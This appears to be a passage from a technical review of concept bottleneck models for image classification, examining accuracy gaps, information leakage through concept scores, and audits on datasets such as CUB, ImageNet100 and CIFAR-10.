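| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4 | 26 | 184 / 55 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4 | 26 | 191 / 46 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| CUB | 200 | 4 | 51 | 358 / 109 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 4 | 51 | 369 / 92 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
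| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 201 | 868 / 339 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The tree uses far fewer concepts per class, but reduces the gap by at most 1.3 points. The reduction doesn't grow with the number of classes, and on ImageNet there was almost no gap to reduce.

The ImageNet tree also has only five nodes, so the average node still has about 200 branches. This makes it a weak test of whether small choices help on large tasks. A deeper tree would have fewer branches per node, but it would also divide the same concepts among more nodes. Wang and Paschke found that with a fixed number of concepts, accuracy fell as trees got deeper. Errors also build up along the path. If three decisions in a row are each right 98% of the time, independently, all three are right only 94% of the time.

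Nearly all of the accuracy loss on CUB comes from replacing features with concepts at each node of the tree. A tree that used the backbone's features directly reached 72.1%, close to the linear probe's 72.4%, while the tree with concepts reached 65.8%.

A tree's advantage may be greater when the concept budget is small. On CIFAR-10, with an NEC (number of effective concepts) of 5, the Concept Flow Model reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for Post-hoc CBM. However, Wang and Paschke made this comparison only on CIFAR-10, which has just ten classes, so the tree had no large choice to split into smaller ones.

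A tree also has to group similar classes. Random groupings lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on CUB and 10.9 on TinyImageNet, probably because no simple concept separates one random group from another. But grouping by similarity leaves the hardest decisions to the last nodes. A few concepts may be enough to separate songbirds from seabirds, but a last node has to separate one gull species from another using only its own share of the concepts.

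## Does a small gap show that the concepts carry the decision?

The accuracy gap measures the accuracy lost by using concepts, but only if the model's decision depends on what the concepts mean. Because a concept score is just a number, it can also hold information about the class that is unrelated to the named concept. This leakage makes a CBM more accurate, so a small gap can mean either that the concepts are good or that the model relies on leaked information instead.

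Suppose a task has two equally common species, herring gulls and California gulls, both with grey backs. The concept "grey back" is true of every bird, so it can't separate the species. But if the model scores every herring gull 0.9 and every California gull 0.8 on that concept, the last layer can separate them perfectly. A person reading the scores would learn only that both species have grey backs.

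Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the class, the score leaks when:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. For the gulls, I(C; Y) is 0 and I(Ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts, for example if the score for "grey back" reveals the colour of the bill. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti, Harbron and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

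### How leakage could hide an effect

Suppose an unconstrained model reaches 90% accuracy on ten classes of everyday objects, and a bottleneck model that uses only the intended meaning of the concepts reaches 86%. On 200 bird species, the figures are 80% and 40%, so the gaps without leakage are 4 and 40 points. If leakage adds 2 points to the bottleneck model's accuracy on the objects and 38 on the birds, both measured gaps are 2 points, and the harder task seems to have no effect on the gap.

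The numbers are invented, but leakage can raise accuracy more when the concepts leave out more information. The last layer learns to use whatever reduces its errors, including differences between concept scores that mean nothing to a person. To find out whether leakage hides a real trend in the accuracy gap, researchers would have to measure leakage on both easy and hard tasks.

### Random strings and Roman law

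A simple test for leakage is to replace the concepts with nonsense. Tapli and colleagues did this on ImageNet100, using either 2,500 random strings, such as "gsankm", or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. A vision-language model called SAIL scored how well each image matched each string or word, and the CBM learned to predict these scores from ResNet-50 features. With a linear concept layer, the CBM was more than 85% accurate in both cases.

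The random strings outnumber the backbone's 2,048 features, so a linear last layer can reproduce the linear probe from their scores. Fewer strings could be enough, because *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proves that if the features vary in only m directions, a classifier can generally recover the features exactly from m random concepts.

Tapli and colleagues' remedy is a non-linear concept encoder, part of their CBM-Suite framework. The encoder has two layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With this encoder, switching from relevant concepts to random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

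The next table gives the results with relevant concepts, which GPT-3 wrote. Distillation is an extra training step described below.

| Model | ImageNet100 | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds | Places365 | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 91.30% | – | – | 47.33% | – | – |
| Linear CBM | 87.96% | 3.3 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| Non-linear CBM | 82.27% | 9.0 | 0.82 | 33.64% | 13.7 | 0.57 |
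| Non-linear CBM with distillation | 85.47% | 5.8 | 0.58 | 35.44% | 11.9 | 0.49 |

On ImageNet100, the accuracy gap nearly triples when the encoder is non-linear. This fits the idea that the linear CBM's smaller gap was partly due to leakage.

But the non-linear encoder doesn't eliminate leakage. The 25-point drop applies to the version with distillation, which was still about 60% accurate with random strings, when guessing would give 1%. Every step after the encoder's ReLU is linear, including the calculation of the concept scores, so the model is still a linear classifier on the encoder's hidden layer. Information in that layer can therefore reach the prediction whatever the concepts are called.

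Some of the 9-point gap may also be unrelated to concepts. The encoder learns to match SAIL's scores, and may discard useful features or train poorly. An unconstrained classifier with the same kind of hidden layer would be a useful control.

Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a concept set before training. Their method converts an image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities p and calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out, and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 are equally strong. With SAIL, entropy was lower for relevant concepts than for Roman law terms by 1.43 on Places365 and 0.84 on ImageNet100, but by only 0.19 on CUB. With CLIP, entropy on CUB was slightly lower for the Roman law terms than for the expert bird attributes.

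The attributes barely stand out in photographs of birds, as you might expect if fine details are hard to score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subtlety, though, because the CUB concepts came from people and the others came from GPT-3.

### Learning from the linear probe

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. In CBM-Suite, the linear probe is the teacher, and the CBM's last layer learns from this loss:

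loss = α × (classification error + sparsity penalty) + β × (mismatch with the teacher)

The weights α and β set the balance between the two parts. Dividing the teacher's class scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities softens its predictions. If the teacher scores an image 4 for English foxhound, 2 for Walker hound and 0 for ambulance, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2, the value used for ImageNet100. The last layer can therefore learn from the teacher that the two hounds look alike, which it couldn't learn from the correct label alone.

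Distillation reduced the gap by 3.2 points on ImageNet100 and 1.8 on Places365. The concept encoder has finished training by then, so the gain must come from information already in the scores. About a third of the original gap on ImageNet100 was therefore due to how the last layer was trained. Tapli and colleagues warn that the distilled models may still use class information outside the named concepts.

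The table gives the accuracy gap on ImageNet100, in points, for each combination of a backbone and one of the four vision-language models used to score the concepts.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 2.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Franca | 94.10% | 0.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

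Replacing the ResNet with the Perception Encoder, the strongest backbone, shrinks the accuracy gap in every column. Measured in log-odds, the gap shrinks only slightly with CLIP and SigLIP, and it grows with SAIL (from 0.57 to 0.66) and FLAIR (from 0.45 to 0.61). Stronger features make the CBM more accurate, but they don't always reduce the proportion by which the bottleneck lowers the ratio of correct to wrong answers.

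The choice of vision-language model affects the gap at least as much. With the ResNet, the gap on the same images is almost five times as large when SAIL scores the concepts as when SigLIP does. SigLIP may score the concepts more accurately, or its scores may contain more information about the class that the concepts don't express. The accuracies alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Two datasets don't make a trend

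Whether the gap is larger on Places365 or ImageNet100 depends on the measure. Places365, which has more classes, has the larger gap in percentage points. But the non-linear CBM without distillation has a log-odds gap of 0.57 on Places365 and 0.82 on ImageNet100, and it makes 26% more errors than the probe on Places365 and twice as many on ImageNet100. Even if the measures agreed, two datasets would be too few to show that the gap grows with the number of classes.

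The datasets also differ in much more than class count. ImageNet100 contains mostly objects and animals, while the other dataset contains scenes. The ResNet-50 had probably trained on the ImageNet classes but not on the scenes. About a fifth of the classes in Tapli and colleagues' ImageNet100 list are dog breeds, so ImageNet100 is not simply the dataset with more distinct classes.

They also report accuracies for CIFAR-100 and CUB, but without a linear probe on the same backbone, so the gap can't be calculated for either dataset. The CUB accuracy is 86.73%, far higher than the bird attributes seem able to support.

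### What the bird attributes can support

Saralajew and colleagues gave the human annotations of each photograph to a small neural network, logistic regression and a set of decision trees. The neural network did best, but it identified only 37.5% of the birds. Widely used CBMs have reported accuracies above 70%, even though they have to recognise the attributes in the photographs first.

Standard CBMs can reach the higher accuracy because they train on Koh and colleagues' labels, which are the same for every image of a species and different for every species. A network that recognises the species by any means can therefore fill in all the species' attributes, including the colour of a belly hidden in the photograph, and the last layer can turn those attributes back into the species. Training rewards this because the labels mark a white belly as present even when it is hidden. The labels agree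 with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a concept layer that reported only visible attributes would match them about that often. Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. Their best CBM's gap of only 2.4 points therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the attributes first and the species second.

If 37.5% were the true limit for the attributes, the gap to their standard model's 82.5% accuracy would be 45 points. This is only a rough indication of how much a small gap could hide. The same explanation could apply to the small gap that Oikarinen and colleagues found on CUB, using a backbone that had already learned the species.

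A concept can help a model identify a class even if its name is meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with phrases like "bird pizza", but kept each phrase assigned to the same species as before. In the examples it gives, the model still identified the bird correctly from one or two of these phrases. VLG-CBM runs its detector for a phrase only on photographs of the assigned species, so any phrase, even a meaningless one, can be a clue to the species.

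Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't solve this problem. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50 and shared labels, a linear classifier identified 72.1% of the birds from the graded scores and 72.6% from the rounded ones. The full list of yes-or-no answers still identifies the species.

Leakage can also occur without shared labels. An ordinary CBM trained on the annotations of individual photographs reached 58.2% accuracy, about 20 points higher than the classifiers that received those annotations directly. Some of this difference could come from real visual evidence that a yes-or-no annotation leaves out, such as how yellow a wing is.

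One experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that the concepts affect what a CBM learns. They pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. Many species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is less strongly associated with any one of them. This makes the CBM less dependent on backgrounds, but it could still infer a belly's colour from the bird's head.

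### Restricting each score to a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. A ResNet-50 can use most or all of the image for every score, so they used BagNets, which compute each feature from a small square patch. For each concept, the model compares every patch with a learned vector and takes the best match as the score. They trained these models on the shared concept labels, froze the scores, and trained a linear classifier to identify the species from them.

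| Backbone | Patch size, pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covers about 2% of the area. Reducing the view to this size cuts species accuracy from 72% to 43%, not far above the 37.5% from the human annotations. Most of the class information in the ResNet's scores therefore seems to come from features that extend beyond a small patch.

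Training the concepts and species together had the opposite effect. With the 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

Even a score from a small patch can come from the wrong part of the body. The researchers checked whether the best-matching patch was near the body part that the concept describes. When the model was trained with shared labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to score body concepts too. When it was trained on the annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

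They also blurred the relevant part of each bird. In the BagNet-33 model, the concept's score fell by 0.44 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. They ran the same test on a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with both a score and a vector. It uses the vectors to predict the class. Its scores fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, so the scores would do little to explain why the prediction changed.

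### How far to trust the audit

Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% figure as the middle of a rough range, not a strict limit, because better annotations could support higher accuracy and a model may detect shades and proportions that a yes or no can't express. Only one crowd worker annotated each photograph, and some recorded body parts that weren't visible. The range has to be wide, since BagNet-33 scored 43% after training on shared labels but only 25% after training on individual annotations.

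Switching to a BagNet may also weaken the network, and small patches make shapes and patterns harder to recognise, as the falling concept accuracy suggests. An unconstrained BagNet would probably lose accuracy on CUB as well, but the experiment doesn't include one, so the 29-point drop can't be read as the amount of leakage.

Still, the audit is good evidence that ordinary accuracy on CUB is a poor measure of how much the decision depends on the attributes. Several tests support this, and the blurring test doesn't depend on comparing different backbones. The exact size of the hidden gap is much less certain.

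### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because few concept sets contain everything a task requires. For example, a model that classifies reptiles without a concept for scales requires another source of that information. Without leakage, it would be less accurate and no better at explaining the part of the decision that the concepts miss.

He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and if each concept's own information stays in a part of the model that a person can correct without disturbing the rest. To encourage this during training, he replaces every predicted concept with its true value and adds a loss that penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong class.

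He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra units with no assigned meaning was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a CBM designed to avoid leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts improved the hybrid's predictions too. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five largest last-layer weights for each species with the CBM. Two training runs of the CBM shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the CBM.

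This is a convincing case that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond sensibly to corrections. But looking only at the five largest weights can miss the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones, and the hybrid's 26-point advantage suggests that the extra units matter a great deal. The hybrid also isn't a CBM in the strict sense, because its prediction doesn't depend on the concept scores alone.

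Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign on an incomplete dataset like CUB, but want researchers to identify where the accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts. Benign or not, leakage reduces the measured gap without making the named concepts any better at separating the classes.

### Is there an audit of an easy dataset?

No one seems to have published a comparable audit of an easy, coarse dataset, so we can't tell whether leakage hides more of the gap on CUB than on a task like CIFAR-10.

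Leakage occurs on CIFAR-10. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* found that random directions can give competitive accuracy there too. When Wang and Paschke used random concepts on CIFAR-10, their tree of small bottlenecks reached 75% accuracy, less than a flat CBM with the same budget. They take this as evidence that the tree resists leakage, but 75% is far above the 10% expected from guessing. A stronger sparsity penalty generally lowered the flat CBM's accuracy with random concepts, so limiting the number of concepts per class probably reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

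The chosen concepts can look odd even when they aren't random. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) lists the concepts that a linear CBM selected for CIFAR-10, about ten per class. It counts 13 clearly irrelevant concepts among those that favour a class, including "fender" for dogs and "ruminant" for birds. The paper's own model selected five such concepts. The lists don't show how much accuracy depends on them.

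CIFAR-10 has no standard human annotations of concepts in individual images, so the main test from the CUB audit can't be repeated there without new labels. RIVAL-10 would be a better choice because it has everyday classes and human attribute labels. Researchers could train a classifier to predict the class from those labels alone, then compare its accuracy with that of a CBM and an unconstrained model on the same images. If the classifier were nearly as accurate as the unconstrained model, the contrast with CUB would be strong evidence that leakage hides a larger gap on the harder task.
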